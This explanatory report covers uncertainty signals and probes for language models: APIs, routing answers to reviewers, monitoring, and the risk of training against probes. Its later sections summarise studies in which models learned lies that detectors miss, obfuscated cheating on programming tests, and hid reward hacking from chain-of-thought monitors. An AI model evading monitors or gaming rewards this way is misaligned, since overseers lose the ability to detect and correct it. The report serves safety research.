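OpenAI began to sell a different kind of probability as token probabilities disappeared from its strongest models. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of a service that runs on GPT-6 Luna, its smallest current model, and answers questions that have a limited set of answers. A developer can ask whether a condition is true and receive an estimated probability (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026), or ask the model to choose from a list or rate something on a scale. For example, Willison (2026), in *Release*, asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0.

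A pharmacy chain could use the service to check another model's replies, for example by asking whether a reply approves more than 1,000 mg of paracetamol in a single dose. Like Rathmayr and colleagues' probe on a second model, this check could miss doubt inside the model that wrote the reply, but it would be cheap. Willison puts the price at 10 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Checking 100,000 replies a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost $10, compared with the extra $18,000 for sampling each reply ten times.

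The probability is useful only if the customer acts on it at the right point. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, noticed people using the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task. Suppose that letting an unsafe dosing reply through is 20 times as costly as having a pharmacist review it. If *p* is the probability that the reply is unsafe, a review is worthwhile when

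20*p* > 1

or when *p* is above 0.05. At the default threshold, a reply with a 30% chance of being unsafe would go straight to the customer, although the expected harm is six times the cost of a review.

This calculation assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, which each customer has to test on its own material. Box, a company that stores business documents, uses the service to route documents and sends the less certain cases to human reviewers. In Box's own evaluation on 30 insurance certificates, the service chose a route about five times as fast as OpenAI's standard API, with the same accuracy. Thirty cases can show a difference in speed, but they are far too few to test calibration. Box's reviewers receive the warnings and are responsible for acting on them, and the customer who owns the document does not need to see a probability.

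### Two displays that people do use

Some confidence displays outside chatbots have lasted for years. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, gives each amino acid in a protein a confidence score from 0 to 100. Biologists usually see the score as a colour on the predicted shape, from dark blue above 90 to orange below 50.

The score, called pLDDT, predicts the result of a precise test. The test takes every residue that lies within 15 ångströms of the scored one in the real structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). It then finds the share of those distances that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averages the four shares. If a residue has 20 such neighbours, and the prediction gets 10, 14, 18 and 20 of the distances right at the four tolerances, the result is

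(0.50 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.775

or 77.5 on AlphaFold's scale. A small network calculates the predicted score from the main model's activations, after training on proteins with known structures. It is a close relative of a probe, and so AlphaFold is a working case of an internal uncertainty signal on display. In 2021, Jumper and colleagues compared the predicted scores with the real test results for 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76.

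Weather forecasters have shown the public the chance of rain for much longer. The US National Weather Service has issued it nationwide since 1965. A 30% chance means that a given point in the forecast area has a 30% probability of getting at least a hundredth of an inch during the stated period.

Both numbers refer to something other people can measure. A chatbot's developer would first have to decide what its number refers to, and the choice matters a lot for long answers. If each of 40 claims independently has a 99.6% chance of being true, the whole answer has only an 85% chance of being free of errors. The developer could honestly display either figure. It is also unclear whether a reply that gives the right total daily dose but a dangerous single dose counts as wrong, half wrong or mostly right.

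People can misunderstand a measure of uncertainty even when it is clearly defined. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities in 2005 what a 30% chance of rain meant, many thought it would rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. New York was the only city where a majority chose the forecasters' meaning. Biologists can make a similar mistake with AlphaFold. A high pLDDT score means that the shape around a residue is probably right, but two well-predicted halves of a protein may still be in the wrong position relative to each other. DeepMind provides a separate measure of confidence in their relative position.

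Feedback can make up for some of this confusion. People who carry an umbrella when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain know by evening whether they needed it, even if they can't explain what the 30% means. Feedback on AlphaFold is slower, but laboratories keep publishing new structures that anyone can compare with its predictions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug may never learn that the answer was wrong, especially if the mistake did no visible harm. Programmers often find out sooner, because faulty code often fails within seconds of running.

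Even users who do get feedback can't check calibration by themselves. Suppose that someone sees five answers a week marked 90% and later learns the truth about one in ten of them. After a year, this person has 26 known outcomes, and the standard error of the accuracy they have observed is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 26) ≈ 0.06

or six percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a true 90% from 80%. With 10,000 checked answers, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, so the job belongs to a developer, a large deployer or an auditor.

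Weather forecasters have long used such checks, and the Brier score comes from a 1950 paper on verifying weather forecasts. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reported that when the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 5% of the time. The channel had deliberately raised its low forecasts because viewers mind unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. Outsiders could detect this distortion by comparing the forecasts with rainfall records.

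Chatbot confidence scores pose a problem that rain forecasts don't, because the model behind them keeps changing. OpenAI's API entry chat-latest points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and the company released or updated the model behind this entry five times between early May and early October 2026. Each update could change how often an answer marked 90% is right. Developers would have to check this again after every update, and users who had learned to trust the number in March might be wrong to trust it in June.

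People also learn things from using a score that its definition doesn't tell them. Biologists have learned that a low AlphaFold score often means that part of the protein has no fixed shape, so the score can be informative even where the prediction is useless. Most chatbot users have had no uncertainty display to learn from in this way. This may partly explain the confusion that Warren and colleagues found in their interviews, and some of it might fade with use.

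A dosing assistant for pharmacy staff could come much closer to the conditions that help AlphaFold and rain forecasts. Its uncertainty score could refer to one event, such as whether the reply breaks a dosing rule. Pharmacists would see the score every working day and could check the reply against the rule within minutes. The pharmacy chain could pool thousands of these outcomes to check the score's calibration. The chain would also need to know when the developer had changed the model, which is harder for a customer to detect without token probabilities.

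## What is the signal worth to a developer who keeps it for monitoring?

A developer sees far more answers than any pharmacy chain, and it can act on an uncertainty signal without showing it to users. It can send doubtful answers to a stronger model or a person, track error rates by model version and topic, or look for answers that sound more certain than the signal warrants. These are all forms of monitoring. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes mistakes among the things that people overseeing an AI system may need to detect.

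Sending doubtful answers elsewhere is the best documented of these uses. Box, for example, already passes its less certain documents to human reviewers. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Xi and colleagues could support the other two uses, but they don't describe any company's monitoring. Both uses are so far best treated as proposals, although companies may already be doing them privately.

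### Sending doubtful answers to a better judge

The system computes the signal for each answer and compares it with a threshold. If the signal shows little doubt, the system sends the answer. Otherwise it holds the answer and replaces it with the judgement of a stronger model or a person. A stronger model can reply within seconds, so it suits a live chat. Human review suits work that can wait, such as processing documents or answering a pharmacy's email.

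A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the result is

accuracy = model's accuracy + errors corrected − right answers spoiled

with each term measured as a share of all answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested whether confidence signals can make this trade worthwhile. They assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets, many of them close to the work of overseeing AI. Some asked whether an assistant's message was deceptive, whether an agent's record of its work looked suspicious, or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Others tested reasoning or factual and cultural knowledge. The researchers recruited 416 online raters and took the most common answer among three of them as the human answer.

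Alone, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.3% of the questions right and the humans got 62.5%. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so a perfect router, which always picked a right answer when either side had one, would have scored 78.0%.

These figures show how good a signal needs to be. The humans corrected 37% of Sonnet's errors (12.7 out of 34.7) and spoiled 24% of its right answers (15.5 out of 65.3). If those rates held for whichever questions the router chose, and *e* were the share of Sonnet's answers to those questions that were wrong, routing would help when

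0.37*e* > 0.24(1 − *e*)

or when *e* is above 0.39. Sonnet was wrong on 35% of all questions, so even a weak signal should have been enough.

The actual gains were close to zero. Shi and colleagues compared Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence, the agreement among five sampled answers, and two scores based on the entropy of those samples. They tried choosing whichever of the human or the model was more confident, choosing the human when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and predicting which would be right from both confidence scores. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, signal, correction and human-model pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination in hindsight, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human or the AI alone.

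Some rules helped a little. When the researchers paired Sonnet with unassisted raters and chose the side whose answers agreed more with one another, accuracy on the test questions was 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%, so this rule captured less than a tenth of the possible gain.

One reason is that humans aren't necessarily more accurate when the model is doubtful. On cultural questions where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, the humans were right in 33 disagreements and Sonnet in 17. On reasoning puzzles with the same level of doubt, Sonnet was right in 17 and the humans in 11. Another reason is that Sonnet was sometimes consistently wrong. On household tasks that the robot should have refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that the humans had judged correctly, and the router kept Sonnet's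 answer every time.

### Better percentages, same mistakes

Shi and colleagues also corrected the signals' percentages, mainly with Platt scaling. This method takes a raw score *s* and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, on answers with known outcomes, so that

p = σ(*as* + *b*)

matches how often the answers are right. The figures below come from an earlier collection of questions.

| Signal | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Brier score after |
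|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.198 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of samples | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.189 |
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.184 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.196 |

After correction, the linear probe had the largest calibration error but the best Brier score, which suggests that it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other signals. Platt scaling, like other rescaling, cannot improve that separation. On the main set of questions, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

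Correction also worked less well within single datasets than across all of them combined. On the main questions, it lowered the calibration error of the signals from commercial models to between 0.04 and 0.09 across the pooled datasets, but the error within single datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. A model that is right 90% of the time on one topic and 50% on another can show 70% confidence on both and look perfectly calibrated overall, while being 20 points off on each.

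Routing with a probe on activations was possible only for Qwen3.5-9B, the small open-weight model. On deception questions, routing with a linear probe scored 47.7%, compared with 46.9% for the humans and 36.9% for Qwen. On household safety tasks, it scored 82.6%, below the humans' 84.7%. No method that used Qwen's internals consistently beat the humans or Qwen alone, whichever scored higher.

These results are discouraging for routing between a model and lay raters of similar ability. They apply less to a dosing assistant backed by pharmacists, who should correct many more errors and change fewer right answers to wrong ones. A developer could also use a second model as the reviewer, which would be faster, but two models are more likely to share a mistake than a model and a human. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and the humans'.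 On seven of the eight datasets, the humans corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate overall.

What the reviewer sees also matters. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters who saw three of its candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. Shi and colleagues did not assign raters to the two conditions at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. But the gap fits the evidence on automation bias, and the researchers suggest testing designs in which reviewers commit to a judgement before seeing any advice.

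### Tracking errors across versions and topics

To track errors, a developer could run the probe on a random sample of answers for each topic and record the share that it flags. That share is not the error rate. If the probe catches a share *t* of errors and wrongly flags a share *q* of right answers, and the true error rate is *e*, the share flagged is

f = *te* + *q*(1 − *e*)

and so

e = (*f* − *q*) / (*t* − *q*)

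Suppose the probe catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. After an update, the flagged share of dosing answers rises from 13.5% to 17%. The formula gives an error rate of 5% before the update and 10% after, so errors have doubled while flags have risen by only about a quarter. With 10,000 answers from each version, chance would move the flagged share by only about 0.4 percentage points, so the rise would be real.

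The rise in the flagged share might still have another cause. If the update left the error rate at 5% but raised the probe's false alarm rate from 10% to 13.7%, the flagged share would also be 17%. This is a serious possibility, because an update changes the activations the probe reads. Comparing flagged shares across topics raises the same problem, since the probe may catch most errors about drug doses but few about tax.

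If experts check 500 fresh dosing answers from each version by hand, they can see the error rate jump from 5% to 10% without a probe. The probe is worth having when there are too many topics to check this way. For 200 topics, checking 500 answers each would take 100,000 expert judgements per update. A probe could scan all 200 topics within hours, and the experts could use the results to decide which to check first. Some checks would still have to be random, to find errors that the probe misses.

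### Firm answers despite internal doubt

A monitor could also compare the signal with the model's stated confidence. It would take the number the model gave, or use a classifier to turn the wording into one, and subtract the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. In the paracetamol example, the model gave its confidence as 9 out of 10, and the invented probe put the chance of a right answer at 31%. The gap of 0.59 suggests that the stated confidence was higher than the model's internal state supported.

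Comparing the model's stated confidence with the probe's estimate may add little for individual answers. If a model gives its confidence as 9 out of 10 on nearly everything, the gap between the two is almost always 0.9 minus the probe's estimate, so sorting answers by the gap gives nearly the same order as sorting them by the probe alone. The comparison is more useful when stated confidence varies, or when the developer averages over many answers. If average stated confidence rises from 85% to 93% between two versions while the probe's average estimate stays at 80%, the new version has probably learned to sound more confident without becoming more accurate. A count of errors would not reveal this fault in training.

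A large gap can also mean that the probe is wrong, so the developer needs to check it on some answers known to be right or wrong before attributing the gap to the model. The gap also doesn't show that the model is being deceptive, because a model's stated confidence normally tracks its internal probabilities only weakly. The developer could train the model to state better-calibrated confidence, as Xi and colleagues did, but using the probe's scores in training may affect the probe.

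### What it costs to run a probe on every request

AI companies already run probes on live traffic, but to estimate whether a request is harmful rather than whether an answer is likely to be wrong. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind probes that read Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini.

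The researchers put the cost of running the probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a language model check each request. The probe they selected had a weighted error rate of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all requests are harmless.

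Kramár and colleagues also tested a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. The design is the same as sending uncertain answers to a stronger model, except that the uncertainty is the probe's about misuse rather than Gemini's about its own answer.

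The main difficulty was material unlike the training data. Simple probes that averaged their scores over a whole prompt did badly on prompts much longer than their training prompts. Probes that used the highest average over any short stretch of text did much better. An uncertainty probe may need similar care with long replies. Every method still missed some attacks, and the researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

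*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe from the AI company Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and scores every token as the company's Beam model reads or writes it. The researchers trained it on more than a million passages taken from long records of agents' work, each passage labelled harmful or harmless by a language model. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless records in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new records. Kimi K3, a general language model reading the text, caught 72.7%.

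The probe did less well on single requests, where three language models outperformed it at low false-alarm rates. The labelling system also left out passages it could not classify with confidence, so the test may have excluded some of the hardest cases.

Alfano and colleagues measured the probe's effect on a running service with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared the four chips that ran Beam, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth chip for the probe cut the loss to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware. Even a small computation can therefore noticeably slow a service when users have to wait for the score.

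Both projects show that running probes at scale is practical, but not that an uncertainty probe would be as accurate as theirs. Training data for an uncertainty probe would also be harder to get. A language model can often recognise a harmful request from the text and a written policy, but someone has to know or look up the right answer before they can label another as wrong.

### OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning

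The closest precedent for keeping a signal private is OpenAI's decision to withhold the text of o1-preview's reasoning. The model, released in September 2024, wrote a long chain of thought before each answer, but ChatGPT users saw only a model-written summary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons for withholding the original: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning.

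If a model's reasoning is legible and reflects how it reached its answer, a monitor could read it for signs of trouble, such as an intention to manipulate the user. This works only if the model has "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form". Training the reasoning to follow company policy or please users could teach the model to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. But reasoning without this training may contain things that OpenAI doesn't want users to read, so OpenAI chose to forgo the training and hide the reasoning. It acknowledged that this decision had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas in its answer.

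Simon Willison, a programmer who builds on language models, complained on the day of the release that customers pay for the reasoning tokens but can't see them (*Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, 2024). He wrote that transparency is "everything" to him, and that hiding key details of how a model handled his prompt felt like "a big step backwards". He also took OpenAI's mention of competitive advantage to mean that it wanted to stop rivals from training on the reasoning.

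His objection is a strong one because a model's reasoning can show why its answer is wrong. A pharmacist who read that two doses of 2,000 mg make 4,000 mg, "within the daily limit", would see at once that the model had not accounted for the limit on a single dose. A summary of the reasoning might leave out the step that shows the mistake.

OpenAI still relies on monitoring its models' chains of thought. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists this monitoring among OpenAI's layers of defence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* called the ability to monitor models a core part of the company's safety cases, which are its arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's current rules on what users may see are less clearly documented than its monitoring.

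### How far the precedent carries over

Training can act directly on the reasoning a model writes. If people rate careful-sounding reasoning more highly, the model learns to produce it. A probe's score instead comes from a separate program that reads the model's activations. If users find the score alarming, the developer can change the display without retraining the model. Users' preferences can affect the signal itself only if they reach the model through training.

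OpenAI's other reasons also apply less to a score. A number can't contain the offensive or dangerous material that might appear in raw reasoning, and one number per answer gives a rival much less to train on than pages of worked solutions. But Willison's objection is weaker too, because a pharmacist who sees a score of 31% has reason to check the answer, though they can't tell from the score what is wrong with it.

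The precedent also doesn't show that hiding a signal keeps it reliable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring of reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI has since reported that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Better pretraining and some design changes help models solve problems without writing out the steps, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. None of these causes depends on whether users see the reasoning. Tests described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also indicate that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

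This decline makes signals from activations more valuable to a developer, since they don't require the model to write its doubts down. It also shows that a developer can lose a private signal through ordinary changes in training. OpenAI's warning against rewarding a model for how it looks to the monitor is the part of its argument that applies here. Hiding a probe's score from users would not keep it reliable if the developer's training rewarded the model for low scores.

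## What happens to the signal when training pressure reaches it?

Rewarding a model for low error scores can lower the scores without removing the errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The strictest response is a rule against training on interpretability tools, which are methods, such as simple probes, for reading what happens inside a model. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, argued that training against a detector of unwanted thoughts partly removes those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice of training on these tools the Most Forbidden Technique. He argued that a developer may train on a model's final output but never on the tools that show how the model produced it, because the developer needs those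 tools to find out when something has gone wrong. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both arguments and agrees with them for language models, but sees a possible exception for systems built differently.

### Gradients and rewards

Training can use a probe's score in two ways. In one, the developer adds the score to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and lets the gradient pass through the probe. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each number to alter the score fastest. For a linear probe it is

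∂p/∂*h* = p(1 − p)*w*

The probe in the paracetamol example applied weights of (0.8, 0.3, −1) to activations of (2, −1, 0.5) and estimated a 69% chance of error. The gradient of that estimate with respect to the activations is about (0.17, 0.06, −0.21). Subtracting it once from the activations gives (1.83, −1.06, 0.71), which lowers the estimate to 61%, although the reply can still recommend the same wrong dose. Real training changes activations indirectly, by updating the model's weights, but the gradient reaches those weights through the activations, so each step still pushes the model towards activations for which this probe estimates a lower chance of error.

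In the other way, the probe's score only changes the reward for a finished answer:

R = r − λp

In this formula, r is the rest of the reward and λ scales the penalty. Suppose the model writes two replies to the paracetamol question, both with r = 1. The probe scores them 0.69 and 0.20, and λ is 1, so their rewards are 0.31 and 0.80. The algorithm makes the second reply more likely, but it has no information about which activations produced either score. Training has helped if the second reply mentions the single-dose limit, but if that reply approves the same 2,000 mg in wording that the probe happens to score as safe, training makes that wording more common.

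*The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, proves that standard reinforcement learning puts no direct pressure on a model to write the same text with different activations, according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review. The training still puts pressure on the text itself. The review also cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models, only through the reward, for written reasoning that revealed cheating, and the models learned to hide the cheating from the monitor.

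### Rewarding a model for making fewer errors

The most encouraging evidence on uncertainty comes from Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. They trained Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, using probe scores as part of the reward. The model wrote long factual answers, and detection probes flagged claims that were probably false. The system then prompted the model, in a separate exchange for each flagged claim, to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes graded the retractions and corrections. The reward multiplied these two probes' scores by the original model's ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic, so nonsense received little reward even if it had a good probe score.

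After 360 training steps, the whole system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of every 100 false claims from the original model, 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer mistakes. Another 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The corrections themselves resolved the other 13. For each correction, the system wrote 32 versions and used the probes to choose among them.

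Much of this gain came from monitoring, since the original model achieved a reduction of around 30% with the same detection probes and inserted corrections but no training. The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't improve by saying less.

An important safeguard was to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training wrote the text, the copy processed it, and the probes read the copy's activations. A given correction therefore got the same probe score throughout training, and only a change in the text could raise that score. If the probes had read the trained model's own activations, a change in how it represented a false claim could have raised the reward while the text stayed just as wrong.

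The probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. In one training run, the reward probes chose corrections about equally well whichever model's activations they read. The detection probes caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. But the detection probes, which are the closest to an uncertainty monitor, never contributed to the reward. Their results show that a developer can train on some probes without ruining others, but not that a monitor would still work if the reward depended on it.

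Developers have a strong financial reason to try this. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimated that checking the same material with a language model and web search would have cost about $344,000.

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, got the opposite result in a student project at Stanford. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model about one twenty-fourth the size of Gemma-3-12B, and Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player must reach a target using each given number exactly once. For example, 97, 46 and 11 make 62 as 97 − 46 + 11. A program can check every answer, and ordinary training on the results of these checks raised the model's accuracy from 29% to 54% on a small test set. A linear probe on the trained model's activations could then separate right answers from wrong ones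 with an AUC of 0.98. Using this probe only to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67% on a larger set.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's estimate the whole reward. Over 100 steps, the average estimated chance of a right answer rose from 45% to 99%, while actual accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. A developer who watched only the probe would have thought the model was almost always right. In a second run, which started from the model before its ordinary training, the estimate also reached 99%, while accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

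The probe had learned to associate correctness with a style of writing. In its training data, right answers tended to come with orderly phrases such as "step by step". At least three such phrases appeared in 15% of responses from the ordinarily trained model and in every response from the second run, where they were no longer related to correctness. One response to the problem above began "Let me analyze this step by step" and then used 97 twice.

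This project also scored answers on a separate copy of the model, but replaced that copy with the latest version each round. A permanently frozen copy would probably not have prevented the collapse, because the main change was in the text. Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that the activations changed too. Before the first run, pushing the activations in the probe's direction gave no clear difference in accuracy from pushing them in a random direction. After it, accuracy was eight percentage points higher with the probe's direction, but with 97 test cases the standard error is about six points.

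A better explanation for the different results is how easily each model could earn the reward honestly. Gemma could retract a doubtful claim, which takes little knowledge. The small Qwen model often couldn't find the right equation, but it could easily write the phrases, and nothing else in its reward counted against a wrong answer.

Multiplying the probe's estimate by the checking program's score prevented the collapse. A wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, whatever the probe estimated. Accuracy on the first answer was 61%, compared with 58% after ordinary training, a difference that could be due to chance. A pharmacy chain could use the same design if software can check a dose against a rule, although it would then have less need for the probe.

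Other projects also combine an internal signal with known answers. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) trains a system that answers from retrieved documents, rewarding it for overlap with a reference answer and penalizing it based on a frozen detector. *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* reports that Qwen3.5-4B improved from 64% to 83% on school mathematics problems when it was rewarded for both right answers and internal features linked to correctness. The reward for right answers may explain much of that gain. By contrast, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* found that a robot's actions could score much higher on internal features without making the robot more successful.

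### Evidence from lie detectors

Research on deception has tested the conditions for success more systematically. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) created 65,000 examples in which a model could either reveal or deny information it has. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe to detect the false denials.

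The probe decided who would judge each response. Simulated expert reviewers judged the flagged responses and preferred the truth. Cheaper reviewers judged the rest and usually preferred a lie. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful response 1 and a detected lie −1. These values determined which response the reviewers were likely to prefer, and the preferences then trained the model. If the probe catches a share *t* of lies, a model that lies without regard to the probe earns on average

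2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

which is more than the 1 point for honesty only if *t* is below one third. Yet some models lied in more than 85% of their responses even though the probe caught around 70% of the lies in the original data. They had learned to tell the kinds of lies that it missed.

Those models were trained with GRPO, an algorithm that has the model write several responses to each prompt and then compares their rewards. Training can therefore find, by trial and error, lies that the detector misses. With DPO, which uses pairs of responses written in advance, models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

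A better detector made GRPO safer. A model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in only 8% of its responses. With a detector that caught about 70%, a strong penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities brought the lying rate close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of responses. When the penalty was set very low, at 0.001, the responses all followed one template, much like those in the Stanford project, which used the same setting with a different algorithm.

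Evasion was sometimes only partial. One model lied in 93% of its responses after training with a detector that caught 57% of lies. Most of these lies scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above honest responses. A lower threshold could have caught those, but with more false alarms.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the work with larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). When the detector caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend is promising, but 14% is still about one response in seven. The researchers ran few tests at the largest size and did not test reasoning models.

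The researchers also found that detectors can become impractical on unfamiliar text. When set to catch nearly all lies, a detector trained on other models' writing flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful responses. A cheaper version of the method, in which the developer penalises every flagged response without asking an expert, worked about as well against lying. But a developer who did the same with an uncertainty probe could penalise many correct answers.

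*The Obfuscation Atlas* examined models that could cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing a test's expected output into their code instead of solving the problem. When a probe penalises such cheating, training can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What the model does | What the probe registers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | Solves the problem | A low score, correctly |
| Open deception | Cheats | A high score, correctly |
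| Obfuscated policy | Cheats, with text that makes the cheating look acceptable to the probe | A low score, even when the original model reads the text |
| Obfuscated activations | Cheats, and represents the cheating differently | A low score on the trained model, though the original model's activations may still give a high one |

A frozen copy removes the reward for obfuscated activations but not for an obfuscated policy, because the copy is given the same misleading text. According to the July review, increasing the penalty from the probe and the penalty for departing from the original model made honesty much more likely. When both penalties were high enough, the honest models passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat. This held for all four models in the study.

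The review describes another study, by ariaw and colleagues, in which a probe with only about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating on programming problems, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to evade monitors, sometimes successfully, so a low score from a monitor doesn't prove that a model is behaving well.

### From deception to uncertainty

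These results apply only partly to uncertainty. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the reward favoured undetected lies. Few people would deliberately reward a model for giving a wrong dose, but training on users' ratings may reward a wrong dose that is stated confidently. A factual error also leaves less to conceal than a lie does, since the right answer may not be encoded in the model.

Honesty is in one respect harder for a model that doesn't know the answer than for one that lies about an incident, because the lying model has the true account in its prompt and could repeat it. A model that doesn't know a drug's single-dose limit can't give the right dose, so its only honest option is to express doubt or refuse. If the rest of the reward penalises "I'm not sure", the easiest way to lower the probe's score may be to keep the wrong answer and reword it.

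Uncertainty probes are also less accurate than the lie detectors in these studies, most of which had AUCs above 0.98 on familiar material. Obeso and colleagues' best probe caught 72% of invented details, which is close to the detection rate at which Cundy and Gleave's models became deceptive under GRPO. The incentives differ too much to treat this similarity as a prediction, but it is a reason not to assume that a probe good enough for monitoring is accurate enough to train on.

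A developer can check a model's factual answers against outside sources, but has no comparable source for checking whether the model is lying about its own aims. A probe that wrongly flags 10% of right answers should flag about 10% of even a perfect model's answers. If the flagged share falls to 5% after training on the probe, fewer errors can't fully explain the drop, and the probe's behaviour must have changed. Pharmacists could then check a sample of the unflagged answers for dangerous doses.

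### Signals that change without a probe in the reward

A developer can avoid this by keeping the probe out of training, but the probe may still stop working. In one experiment in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, the reward contained no probe score. The models wrote short programs and could see the test that would grade them, and a penalty on length made copying the test's expected output the best strategy. The AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 before training to between 0.38 and 0.66 afterwards. Those below 0.5 tended to rank honest programs as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

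A new probe trained on examples of this cheating reached an AUC of 1.00, so the information was still there. The share of the models' responses calling the cheating acceptable also rose, from 10–40% to 45–65%. The models seem to have stopped representing it as deception, so it no longer matched the pattern the old probes detect. Adding a probe penalty to the reward did not increase this drift.

Ordinary training can distort token probabilities too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct mathematics answers and tested it on problems from a 2024 competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the study's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The variance of the confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so confidence differed little between answers. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) found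 that overconfident errors accumulate under this kind of training because it mistakenly reinforces some wrong lines of reasoning. It proposes penalising confident mistakes more heavily than tentative ones.

Training does not always damage these signals, and one can improve while another gets worse. In the Stanford project, ordinary training on right answers raised the AUC of a newly fitted correctness probe from 0.90 to 0.98. A probe fitted before that training still scored 0.95 on the trained model, nearly as high as the new one.

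One possible reason is that the Countdown reward favoured correctness, which the probe measured, while the programming reward favoured the cheating that the probes were supposed to flag. If this explanation is right, an uncertainty probe is most at risk when training rewards convincing wrong answers, whether or not anyone outside the company can see the probe's score.

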